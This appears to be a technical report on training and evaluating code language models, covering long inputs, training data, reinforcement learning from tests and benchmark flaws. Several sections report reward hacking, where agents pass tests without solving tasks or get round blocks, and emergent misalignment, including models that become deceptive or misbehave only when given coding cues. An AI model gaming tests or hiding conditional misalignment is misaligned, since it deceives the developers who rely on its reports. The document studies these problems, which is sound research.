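The higher base leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the others. With the old base, the slowest pair turned only 27 degrees across the 4,096 tokens of a Llama 2 input. Over 100,000 tokens it would have made almost two full turns, reaching angles that never occurred in training. It turns only 7 degrees over that distance with the new base. The change also makes attention fade less with distance, so faraway tokens have more influence on the next prediction.

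Rozière and colleagues tested this by hiding a function that returned a two-digit number in a long stretch of Python code and asking for the number at the end. With 8,000 tokens of code and the function at the beginning, an early 7-billion-parameter model always failed if they only raised the base or only trained it on longer inputs. It always succeeded when they did both.

Meta advertised improvements on inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. The same test gave less consistent results beyond the training length of 16,384:

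| Model | 16,000 tokens: function at start | 20% in | 40% in | 24,000 tokens: function at start | 20% in | 40% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 54.7% | 100% | 98.4% | 3.1% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 13B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.1% | 6.3% |
| 34B | 95.3% | 96.9% | 100% | 81.3% | 0% | 81.3% |

With 24,000 tokens of input, every Code Llama model had at least one position where it almost never found the number. The main evidence that the models can handle 100,000 tokens is that perplexity on large source files kept falling well beyond 16,384 tokens and rose only slightly after 100,000. But a model can predict most tokens from nearby code, so low perplexity does not show that it can find a particular detail far back. In another test, long-input training raised the share of lines that the models completed exactly by 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but the files averaged only about 17,000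 tokens. Code Llama could continue a file of 100,000 tokens without its predictions getting much worse, but programmers could not rely on it to use everything in that file. Long-input training also lowered its scores on short problems, by an average of 0.5 points on HumanEval and 1.9 on MBPP.

Developers still extend input length by raising the base and training further, but on a larger scale. In *OctoLong*, Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026) raised the base from 1 million to 10 million and extended Qwen3 models from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. They estimate that the input length of open-weight models has doubled every five months on average. Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained on inputs of 262,144 tokens, 64 times the length used for Llama 2.

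### Whole repositories

Longer inputs allow training on a whole project at once, as Lozhkov and colleagues did for StarCoder2. They put a marker between files and included the project's name and the file paths in only half of the examples, so the model could also work without them.

The order of the files, which was random in StarCoder2's training, seems to matter surprisingly little. Sapronov and Glukhov (2025) of JetBrains compared many arrangements in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*. They took OpenCoder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, extended its inputs from 4,096 tokens to 16,384 and raised its rotary base from 10,000 to 500,000. The model then had to write the next line of a Python file, in cases where that line used something defined elsewhere in the project:

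| Further training | Exact matches with 16,384-token inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Single files only | 45.2% |
| Python files, the nearest in the folder structure placed last | 48.8% |
| Other arrangements, including random order | 46.8–48.7% |

Most of the improvement came from adapting to the new rotary base, which the model could do even with single files. Text from the rest of the repository added at most 3.6 points. This supports StarCoder2's use of a random order, at least for completing single lines with a small model. An agent changing several connected files probably depends more on what the model has learned about whole projects, and the Qwen Team found repository data more useful than single files.

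Newer methods focus on choosing text whose parts depend on each other. Many repositories are collections of exercises or scripts that never use one another. Singhal and colleagues therefore kept a repository only if at least 20% of its code files (10% for Ruby) were linked by imports, which are statements that load code from another file. They put the main README first and placed connected files next to each other. The resulting dataset had about 104 billion tokens.

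Paul and colleagues also follow these connections into other projects. Their software starts from one Python file, finds the definition of each function and class it uses, then the definitions that those rely on, and so on for up to ten steps. It puts the deepest definitions first and the original file last. The resulting texts have a median length of 201,000 tokens, compared with 4,900 for the ordinary repositories in their comparison. Paul and colleagues report substantial gains on long-input tasks after making such texts 12% of a training mix. But the mix in their comparison also differed in other ways, with 30% books instead of 10% and 4% academic papers instead of 19%, so the new texts may not account for all of the gains.

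Developers also have to fit documents of different lengths into inputs of a fixed size. The simplest way is to join all the documents and cut the result at regular intervals, but many inputs then begin in the middle of a file, without the definitions that appear earlier in it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes packing whole documents together where they fit and splitting only those that exceed the limit. This leaves a little unused space in some inputs, but it improved results, especially on long tasks.

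### The Code Llama and StarCoder2 training runs

Each version of Code Llama went through three or four of the stages below, which include the general training of Llama 2. The figures apply to the models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters:

| Stage | Tokens | Which versions |
|---|---|---|
| General training (Llama 2) | 2 trillion | All |
| Code training | 500 billion | All |
| Further training, mostly on Python | 100 billion | Python version |
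| Long inputs | about 6 to 20 billion | All |
| Instruction tuning | about 5 billion | Instruct version |

Rozière and colleagues trained the later 70-billion-parameter model slightly differently. Its code training used a trillion tokens, its Instruct version started from the Python version, and only the base model went through the long-input stage. When developers train an existing model further, they often lower the learning rate, which makes each parameter change smaller, to preserve what the model has learned. For Code Llama, however, keeping Llama 2's original learning rate gave the best results.

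Lozhkov and colleagues trained the StarCoder2 models from scratch and went through the data about five times:

| Model | Distinct tokens | Passes through the data | Tokens in the main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 622 billion | 4.98 | 3.1 trillion |
| 7B | 659 billion | 5.31 | 3.5 trillion |
| 15B | 913 billion | 4.49 | 4.1 trillion |

Each model then trained on another 200 billion tokens with long inputs. The two smaller models learned from 17 widely used programming languages instead of 619, because Lozhkov and colleagues expected that adding more languages would leave less of a small model's limited capacity for each one.

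These are very large amounts of text for small models. A developer could have used the same computation to train a larger model on less data, and would probably have reached a better score. But a model is trained once and run many times, and a smaller model needs less computation for each run, so training a small model for longer can take less computation overall. StarCoder2-3B scored 31.7% on HumanEval, compared with 29.3% for the first-generation StarCoderBase, which has 15 billion parameters.

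The two approaches differed less in total computation than in the length of their code training. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training is six times the parameters times the tokens. By this estimate, Code Llama 7B's code training took about a seventh of the computation that StarCoder2-7B needed, or about two-thirds if Llama 2's training is included. In Lozhkov and colleagues' tests, StarCoder2-7B scored 35.4% on HumanEval and Code Llama 7B scored 33.5%. StarCoder2-7B was weaker for its size than the other two StarCoder2 models, and its developers could not explain why. The 15-billion-parameter model performed well even though an error in reading the settings gave it a lower rotary base than the developers had intended.

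### What specialisation added

Code Llama allows a direct comparison between a general model and its specialised successor. These are the HumanEval scores that Rozière and colleagues reported for a single attempt:

| Parameters | Llama 2 | Code Llama | Code Llama – Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 12.2% | 33.5% | 38.4% |
| 13B | 20.1% | 36.0% | 43.3% |
| 34B | 22.6% | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| 70B | 30.5% | 53.0% | 57.3% |

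The smallest Code Llama scored higher than the largest Llama 2, which has ten times as many parameters, though Llama 2 led on MBPP by 45.4% to 41.4%. Code Llama was also trained on 500 billion more tokens, and Meta did not train Llama 2 on the same amount of extra general text for comparison. But the longer training alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. Only 80 billion of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens were code, and Code Llama's additional training added more than 400 billion.

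The models lost some of their general ability after specialisation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the 34-billion-parameter model's score fell from 42.2% to 32.7%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 14.7% to 13.0%.

Rozière and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on Code Llama's data. It took 500 billion tokens to reach the loss that Code Llama had reached after 260 billion, so starting from Llama 2 saved about half of the code training. This was worthwhile for Meta because Llama 2 already existed, but the saving alone would not have justified 2 trillion tokens of general training. The gap between the two models was still growing when training ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained mainly on code would eventually catch up.

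The comparison also relies on loss, which may not predict how well a model performs after fine-tuning, the further training on example tasks that follows pretraining. Singhal and colleagues found that loss on unseen code did not reliably predict this for their models. They therefore gave the same fine-tuning to models with and without mid-training and compared the results on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs reported faults in real Python projects.

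The experiments used NVIDIA's general Nemotron models, and the gains were much smaller than Code Llama's. For a model with 30 billion parameters, mid-training on 500 billion tokens raised the score from 60.7% to 64.5%. On a version of the test with other programming languages, it rose from 55.8% to 62.8%. An earlier trial with 100 billion tokens suggests that most of the improvement came from records of agents at work, which made up a tenth of the mixture. The full mixture raised the score from 59.7% to 63.5%. Without those records, the model scored only 60.5%, a gain no larger than the normal variation between runs. The tests are different, but the most likely reason for the smaller gains is that the Nemotron model had already learned a lot about code before the extra training, while Llama 2 had not.

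## Training a model to follow requests and pass tests

To train a base model to follow requests, developers need examples of requests and good answers. In most subjects, people have to write or judge those answers, which is slow and expensive. Code is easier because a computer can run a program and compare its results with the expected ones. Developers can have a model write many programs, discard those that fail their tests and train on the rest, or they can use the test results as a reward. Both methods train the model to pass the tests, so any errors in the tests carry over into the training.

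### Code Llama's self-generated examples

Rozière and colleagues at Meta had few examples of coding requests for training the Instruct version of Code Llama, and they wanted to avoid paying professional programmers to write more. They had Llama 2 70B write 62,000 interview-style programming questions, and about 52,000 remained after they removed exact duplicates. For each question, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama wrote a set of tests and ten Python solutions. The team ran the solutions against the tests and kept the first one that passed, along with its question and tests. This produced about 14,000 examples, from just over a quarter of the questions.

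This method can miss mistakes because the same model wrote the tests and the solutions, and running the code exposes a mistake only when the two disagree. Suppose a question asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the model overlooks the word "distinct". For the list `[5, 5, 3]`, its test may expect 5 when the right answer is 3. A solution with the same misreading then passes and enters the training data, while a correct solution fails.

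The training examples mostly helped the models follow instructions about format. On MBPP with three worked examples in the prompt, they raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 46.2% to 49.4%. Without worked examples, its score rose from 20.4% to 40.2%, because before this training it had sometimes failed to present its code in the required form. The 7-billion-parameter model already used the required form, and its score on the same test barely changed, from 37.6% to 37.4%.

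Most of the remaining tuning data came from Meta's earlier work on making Llama 2 helpful and safe. Rozière and colleagues also mixed in some of the pretraining data, 6% code and 2% ordinary text, so that the model would not lose what it had learned. Instruction tuning as a whole raised the 13-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 36.0% to 42.7% but lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's from 48.8% to 41.5%. Rozière and colleagues observed that longer tuning tended to reduce coding performance because the data emphasised safety.

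### Building tasks that a computer can check

Preparing a model to work as an agent on a real project requires different tasks from interview questions. Each one needs a complete project, a description of something wrong with it, and an environment in which the code runs. Such tasks were scarce until recently. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) presented 2,438 of them, from 11 Python projects. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen Team built two collections of more than 800,000 tasks each.

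For the first collection, *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and kept about a million that were of manageable size and included tests. An agent then had to install each project's dependencies and write a script that failed on the faulty version and succeeded on the repaired one. When the script did not do both, the agent received the result and tried again, which raised the success rate on a trial set from 82.6% to 94%.

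A script can also tell the two versions apart without running the program, which makes it useless for judging a different repair. The Qwen Team therefore added a check in which the model that drove the agent inspected each script and rejected those that did this. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the same script-writing task on 320 test cases, 85.0% of its scripts distinguished the two versions, but only 77.8% did so by running the code.

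The result was 807,693 tasks from about 53,000 projects. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some descriptions are ambiguous and some tests do not match the task. They trained a model to find such cases, but it agreed with human judgements only 78.7% of the time.

For the second collection, the Qwen Team planted bugs in 5,019 projects that already had working environments. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the team used models to rewrite some parts of the code and simple rules to alter others. The team kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing the change made them pass again. A model then wrote a description of the problem, and the team hid the failing tests from the agent. This yielded 851,898 tasks, about 170 per project. Planted bugs are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may differ from the mistakes programmers make.

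### Mid-training and the choice of scaffold

During mid-training, Qwen3-Coder-Next learned partly from records of an older model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempting tasks in several scaffolds. The Qwen Team discarded attempts that failed, never finished or contained malformed commands. The team tried to use as little synthetic material as possible, because too much can make a model's answers less varied and the model less able to adapt to other tasks.

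Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested such records separately. They trained a Qwen3-Next model on 500,000 successful attempts, totalling 30 billion tokens. Its score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 31% to over 46% on a version with more programming languages. NVIDIA's experiments with Nemotron also suggest that this training helps.

Training on more records from one scaffold steadily improved the model's results in that scaffold, but the improvement carried over poorly to others. Records from OpenHands, a scaffold designed closely around software repair, helped little in SWE-agent, while records from SWE-agent helped moderately in OpenHands. The model had evidently learned how to work in a particular scaffold as well as how to repair software.

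### Supervised fine-tuning and four experts

The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, which, like Code Llama's instruction tuning, uses example answers. The Qwen Team made the checks more realistic by having an agent act as the user. The agent ran the code or commands in a proposed answer and judged from the results whether they solved the user's problem. Another model compared pairs of answers for accuracy, usefulness and style.

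From this model the team trained four experts, each with different data:

- The web development expert learned from pages that had passed two checks. A model that can interpret images examined screenshots of each page, and software then clicked its buttons and filled in its forms.
- The user experience expert learned to work with the many editors and command-line programs that people use with coding models.
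- The question-answering expert practised problems that it could answer in one response.
- The software engineering expert worked through long tasks in the environments described above.

The user experience expert addressed part of the scaffold problem. An agent acts by writing a tool call, which is structured text that makes the scaffold run a command or edit a file. Different scaffolds expect different formats. The Qwen Team collected 21 formats and trained models on increasing numbers of them, keeping the amount of data the same. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of formats.

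On the team's own test of five real scaffolds, Qwen3-Coder-Next formatted an average of 92.7% of its calls correctly, slightly behind DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.7%. GLM-4.7 scored 100% in one scaffold and 0% in another. A model can therefore fail completely in an unfamiliar scaffold for reasons largely unrelated to programming. Training on varied formats helps, but it does not teach a model the working habits that suit each scaffold.

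### Reinforcement learning from test results

The last two experts also learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and an algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on its Code World Model, describes one version. For programming-contest problems, an attempt receives a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem.

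The function that adds 1 to every element of a list makes a small example. Suppose the model writes eight attempts and the test uses the input `[1, 2, 3]`. Seven attempts read `return [i + 1 for i in l]` and pass. One continues with `range(len(l))` instead of `l` and fails. The average reward is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. Subtracting this average from an attempt's reward gives its advantage:

- each passing attempt: 1 − 0.75 = 0.25
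- the failing attempt: −1 − 0.75 = −1.75

The algorithm changes the parameters in the direction that increases

A₁ ln P₁ + A₂ ln P₂ + … + A₈ ln P₈

where A is an attempt's advantage and P is the probability that the model gives to the whole attempt. Since ln P is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, this resembles pretraining with two differences. The model wrote the text itself, and each text has a weight, which can be negative.

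All eight attempts begin with `return [i + 1 for i in`. The weights on these shared tokens add up to 7 × 0.25 − 1.75 = 0, so they cancel out. What remains is the point where the attempts diverge, and there the update makes `l` more likely and `range` less likely. Nobody had to tell the algorithm which token was wrong. (CWM also limits the size of each change and gives longer attempts more weight in the average, which the example ignores.)

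The size of the advantages depends on how many attempts pass:

| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect on the model, but the model learns nothing from a problem that it always or never solves. Meta therefore removed software tasks that the model solved more than 95% of the time. For tasks that it never solved, Meta added the hidden test to the prompt as a hint, which raised the success rate from zero to about 30%. Meta removed the hints later in training. The Qwen Team also filtered its tasks by how often the model passed them.

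The table also shows why weak tests are a problem. With the input `[0, 1, 2]`, the faulty program returns the right answer, so all eight attempts pass and the model learns nothing about the mistake. For the question-answering expert, the Qwen Team tried to reduce such errors by voting. Models wrote several candidate tests and, independently, several solutions, and the team kept the tests on which the solutions agreed most. Voting removes occasional mistakes but not a misunderstanding that most of the solutions share. Some of these tasks asked the model to write secure code or fix a vulnerability, and their tests checked security as well as function.

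For the software engineering expert, an attempt was a whole session of reading files, running commands and making edits. The reward depended mainly on whether the final result completed the task. The Qwen Team added penalties for malformed tool calls and for sessions that ran too long. The average session still grew from 50 turns to 130 during training as the model learned to work longer on a problem. In a separate experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on their tasks to raise a smaller Qwen model's score on the multilingual test from about 32% to 42%.

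Finally, the Qwen Team distilled the four experts into the model from the supervised stage, meaning that it trained this model to reproduce their abilities. It did this so that users could run a single model without choosing an expert for each request.

### Reward hacking

A test result is only a substitute for what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the reward while bypassing or damaging the intended objective. In coding, an agent does this when it passes the tests without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning then makes the behaviour more common, because the algorithm uses only the reward, which is high.

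The Qwen Team took the usual precautions against reward hacking before training its software engineering expert, but as the model became more capable, it found new ways around them. The team then added a rule that automatically blocks these actions and tells the agent they are prohibited. After inspecting records of the agent's work by hand, the team reported that the block had effectively eliminated the hacking. This is encouraging, but inspectors can only find behaviour they recognise, and the original precautions had also seemed sufficient until the model improved.

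### Emergent misalignment from insecure code

Fine-tuning on code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to code. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, writes that models trained this way praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and the code-specialised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

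Betley and colleagues had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude nonsense. On eight selected questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The 6% figure better indicates how common the behaviour was, because the researchers had picked the eight questions for their interesting results.

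The effect did not appear in two control models, one trained on secure code and the other on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a security course. This suggested that the important factor was the apparent intention to deceive the user, not the insecure code itself.

Later experiments confirmed the effect but found it less general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models, training each on both secure and insecure code. Only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both of their training runs. Size alone cannot explain this, since the Qwen coder in the original study had only 32 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in GPT-4.1 and two large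 Qwen models. Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. One explanation is that the model learned to represent malicious characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning makes it act like one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for patterns of internal activity that became stronger after such fine-tuning. When they strengthened one pattern, associated with toxic characters, an ordinary GPT-4o became misaligned, and when they weakened it, misaligned models behaved better.

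Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect depends on the training data rather than on a general change of character. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, including the Qwen coder, closer questions tended to produce more malicious answers after training (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness). They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code, but removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that second model more misaligned. The OpenAI experiments are good evidence that one internal pattern can control the behaviour in GPT-4o, but this result makes it unlikely that the same pattern explains the behaviour in every model and dataset.

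The form of the training data also affects how much misalignment it causes. Li and colleagues found that the same content produced about half as much misalignment on average when written as code as when written as advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that training on human-written texts about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas training on synthetic questions and answers based on the same texts did. Insecure files that programmers publish by mistake, or that an attacker plants in a pretraining collection, may therefore be less likely to cause misalignment than thousands of insecure answers to users, though neither experiment tested this directly.

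Training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, but some remedies appear simple. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment by training the model on 200 harmless examples after the insecure code.

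But a model can pass the usual tests and still be misaligned in other circumstances. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the eight original questions were misaligned, but when the prompt told it to write its answer inside Python code, 22.3% were. Models trained on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code were also still misaligned when given coding cues, as was a GPT-4.1 model trained on the educational version, which had looked safe in the original study. These results fit Li and colleagues' finding, because a coding cue makes a question more like the training data. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on code of uncertain quality should therefore test its general behaviour with both ordinary questions and prompts that look like coding tasks.

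Reward hacking can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to reward hack on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a broader change after training Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems, with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to exploit them. The model became more misaligned in unrelated scenarios, such as one in which it could frame a colleague for misconduct, but only in runs where it learned to exploit the tests.

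The effect largely disappeared when the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable in this case, probably because the model no longer associated the behaviour with wrongdoing. Teaching the model the same idea beforehand, through about 56,000 synthetic documents, did not work. It expressed approval of reward hacking when asked, but became more misaligned than models without this preparation. Changing the prompt may not be a complete solution. In Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, similar prompts prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but the misalignment returned when a later prompt resembled the one from training.

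## Measuring whether generated code works

Researchers evaluate a finished model with tests much like those developers use to train it. They give the model a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, run the programs it writes and report the share that pass. The result measures functional correctness, or whether a program does what the task requires. But a wrong program can pass weak tests, and a model can score well because it saw the answers in training. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold.

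### A HumanEval problem and its tests

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand, because Codex might already have seen solutions to problems from the web. Each prompt gives the first line of a Python function and a description, and the model writes the rest. This is one of the problems, slightly reworded and without its examples:

```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    """Return the sorted, distinct elements found in both lists."""
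```

Software then runs the finished function on four tests (in the original, the first two also appear in the prompt as examples):

```python
assert common([1, 4, 3, 34, 653, 2, 5], [5, 7, 1, 5, 9, 653, 121]) == [1, 5, 653]
assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4]) == [2, 3, 4]
assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], []) == []
```

A correct solution is `return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))`. Here `set` removes repeated elements, `&` keeps those found in both lists, and `sorted` puts them in order. Now suppose that a model forgets the sorting:

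```python
    return list(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

This program is wrong but passes all four tests. Python's usual implementation places whole numbers in a small set according to their remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in ascending order. None of the tests has common elements such as 1, 6 and 8, for which the function returns `[8, 1, 6]` because 8 has a remainder of 0.

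ChatGPT made essentially this mistake, as Liu, Xia and colleagues found in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). They built EvalPlus, which adds tests to existing benchmarks. A language model generates some inputs, software creates many variations of them, and a reference solution supplies the correct outputs. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original tests and 76.2% on the extended ones, so 20 of its 145 apparently correct solutions were wrong. Liu and colleagues also found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions.

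### pass@k

A model that draws its tokens at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore often generate several programs for each problem and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. If n programs were generated and c of them passed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no passing program. For 20 programs, of which 5 passed:

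| k | Selections with no passing program | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3,003 of 15,504 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 3,003 of 184,756 | 0.98 |

A benchmark's overall score is the average over all its problems. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.76 for five attempts. Chen and colleagues rejected it because its estimates are too low on average.

The 0.81 figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs is right. A programmer who picks one at random still has a 25% chance of getting a correct one. Codex's results showed that the model's own probabilities are only a partial guide to the right program.

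Choosing by another measure of quality can even produce worse results. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, generated up to 16 programs per task and used a ranking that gave weight to a static analyser's results to choose one. For two of Google's Gemma models, generating more programs lowered the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests. Therefore, pass@1 is usually the better guide for a programmer who will accept the first answer, while pass@k is relevant if reliable tests can identify the correct program.

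### From single functions to whole projects

MBPP (2021) is a collection of 974 short Python problems from Google researchers, most with three tests each. MultiPL-E translates the prompts and tests of HumanEval and MBPP into other programming languages (18 in its first version), so researchers can compare a model's Python with its Rust or Java. All of these benchmarks ask for short pieces of code that don't depend on a larger project.

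SWE-bench (2023) tests models on faults that programmers have reported and repaired in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The model receives the report and the project as it was before the repair, and must change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. Others already pass and should keep passing, which shows that the change has not broken something else.

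Many of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected valid fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaned-up version with 500 tasks, selected from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed, with three engineers reviewing each task. SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and generally requires larger changes.

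Terminal-Bench covers other work at the command line. Each task gives an agent written instructions and a container, an isolated environment with the necessary files and programs. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from version 4.0 in which the agent must rebuild part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The new code has to determine whether two networks have the same structure, and be at least 5,000 times faster than NetworkX on average. The agent must pass two sets of hidden checks, one comparing the code's answers with those of NetworkX and the other measuring its speed on pairs of networks with 300 nodes.

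| Benchmark | Task | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Complete a Python function | The function passes all its tests |
| MBPP | Write a short Python program | The program passes all its tests |
| MultiPL-E | Solve HumanEval and MBPP problems in other languages | The program passes the translated tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a reported fault in a Python project | Tests of the repair pass, and older tests still pass |
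| SWE-bench Pro | Make larger changes to a wider range of projects | The same |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete a job at the command line | The resulting files and programs pass all the checks |

### Faulty tests, contamination and saturation

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

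In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one task's tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description left out. One task came from a pull request that fixed three problems with a mathematical function, but the task described only one of them, so models that fixed it correctly still failed the tests for the other two.

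About 16% of the benchmark's tasks (82 of 500) are faulty, even if all the tasks that OpenAI did not audit are sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier estimated 5–10% in its guide *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to this because its tasks come from popular public projects, which model developers collect for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns, trying to get them to reproduce the answer from memory. Another model checked the clearest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

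All three models had memorised some of the tasks. Given part of one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential code of the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced both the problem and the fix from a task's ID number. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised, so these examples don't show how much contamination raised their scores.

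Contamination can also help a model pass a faulty test. The tests for one task in the Django web framework required an option called `edit_only`, which the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the option from around Django 4.1. A model without this knowledge could write a correct fix and still fail the tests.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. The leading score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, and Kadam reports that it had reached 97.00% by 1 September 2026. A system with this score fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so if the tests had not changed, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible as written. Some of these passes may be good guesses about how the maintainers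 would write the repair, but knowledge of the original repairs probably explains many of them.

The strongest models also score close to the maximum on HumanEval+, which can mislead researchers who use it to compare methods. Kadam tested ten methods for improving the quality of generated code. With the two most accurate models, almost every method lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by 9.94 percentage points. But on problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, none of the methods changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam concludes that much of the loss was specific to HumanEval+, which the models had probably seen. Researchers who used only that benchmark would have concluded that the methods make generated code less correct.

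OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. It found some contamination there too, but the cases were rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Scale AI took the benchmark's public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, partly to discourage model developers from training on them. Scores on this benchmark have also risen quickly. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, compared with 69.2% for Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8.

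### The scaffold's share of the score

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified. When it retested key models, their scores improved significantly, although the models had not changed. The scaffold may account for only part of the improvement, because the environments and token limits changed too.

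The difference between scaffolds can also be small. On LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well agents design code libraries, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 45.1% with the simple scaffold mini-SWE and 44.1% with OpenAI's own Codex. But GPT-6 Astra is a strong model that can evidently use both scaffolds. The difference could be much larger when a scaffold is unfamiliar to the model, as GLM-4.7's malformed tool calls suggest.

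Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Claude Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks related to cybersecurity or biology, so Vals AI, a testing company, let older Claude models take over when it did. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the model scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with this help and 79.03% when every task that needed help counted as a failure. The higher score describes the combined service a customer might use, while the lower one better reflects Fable 5.1 itself.

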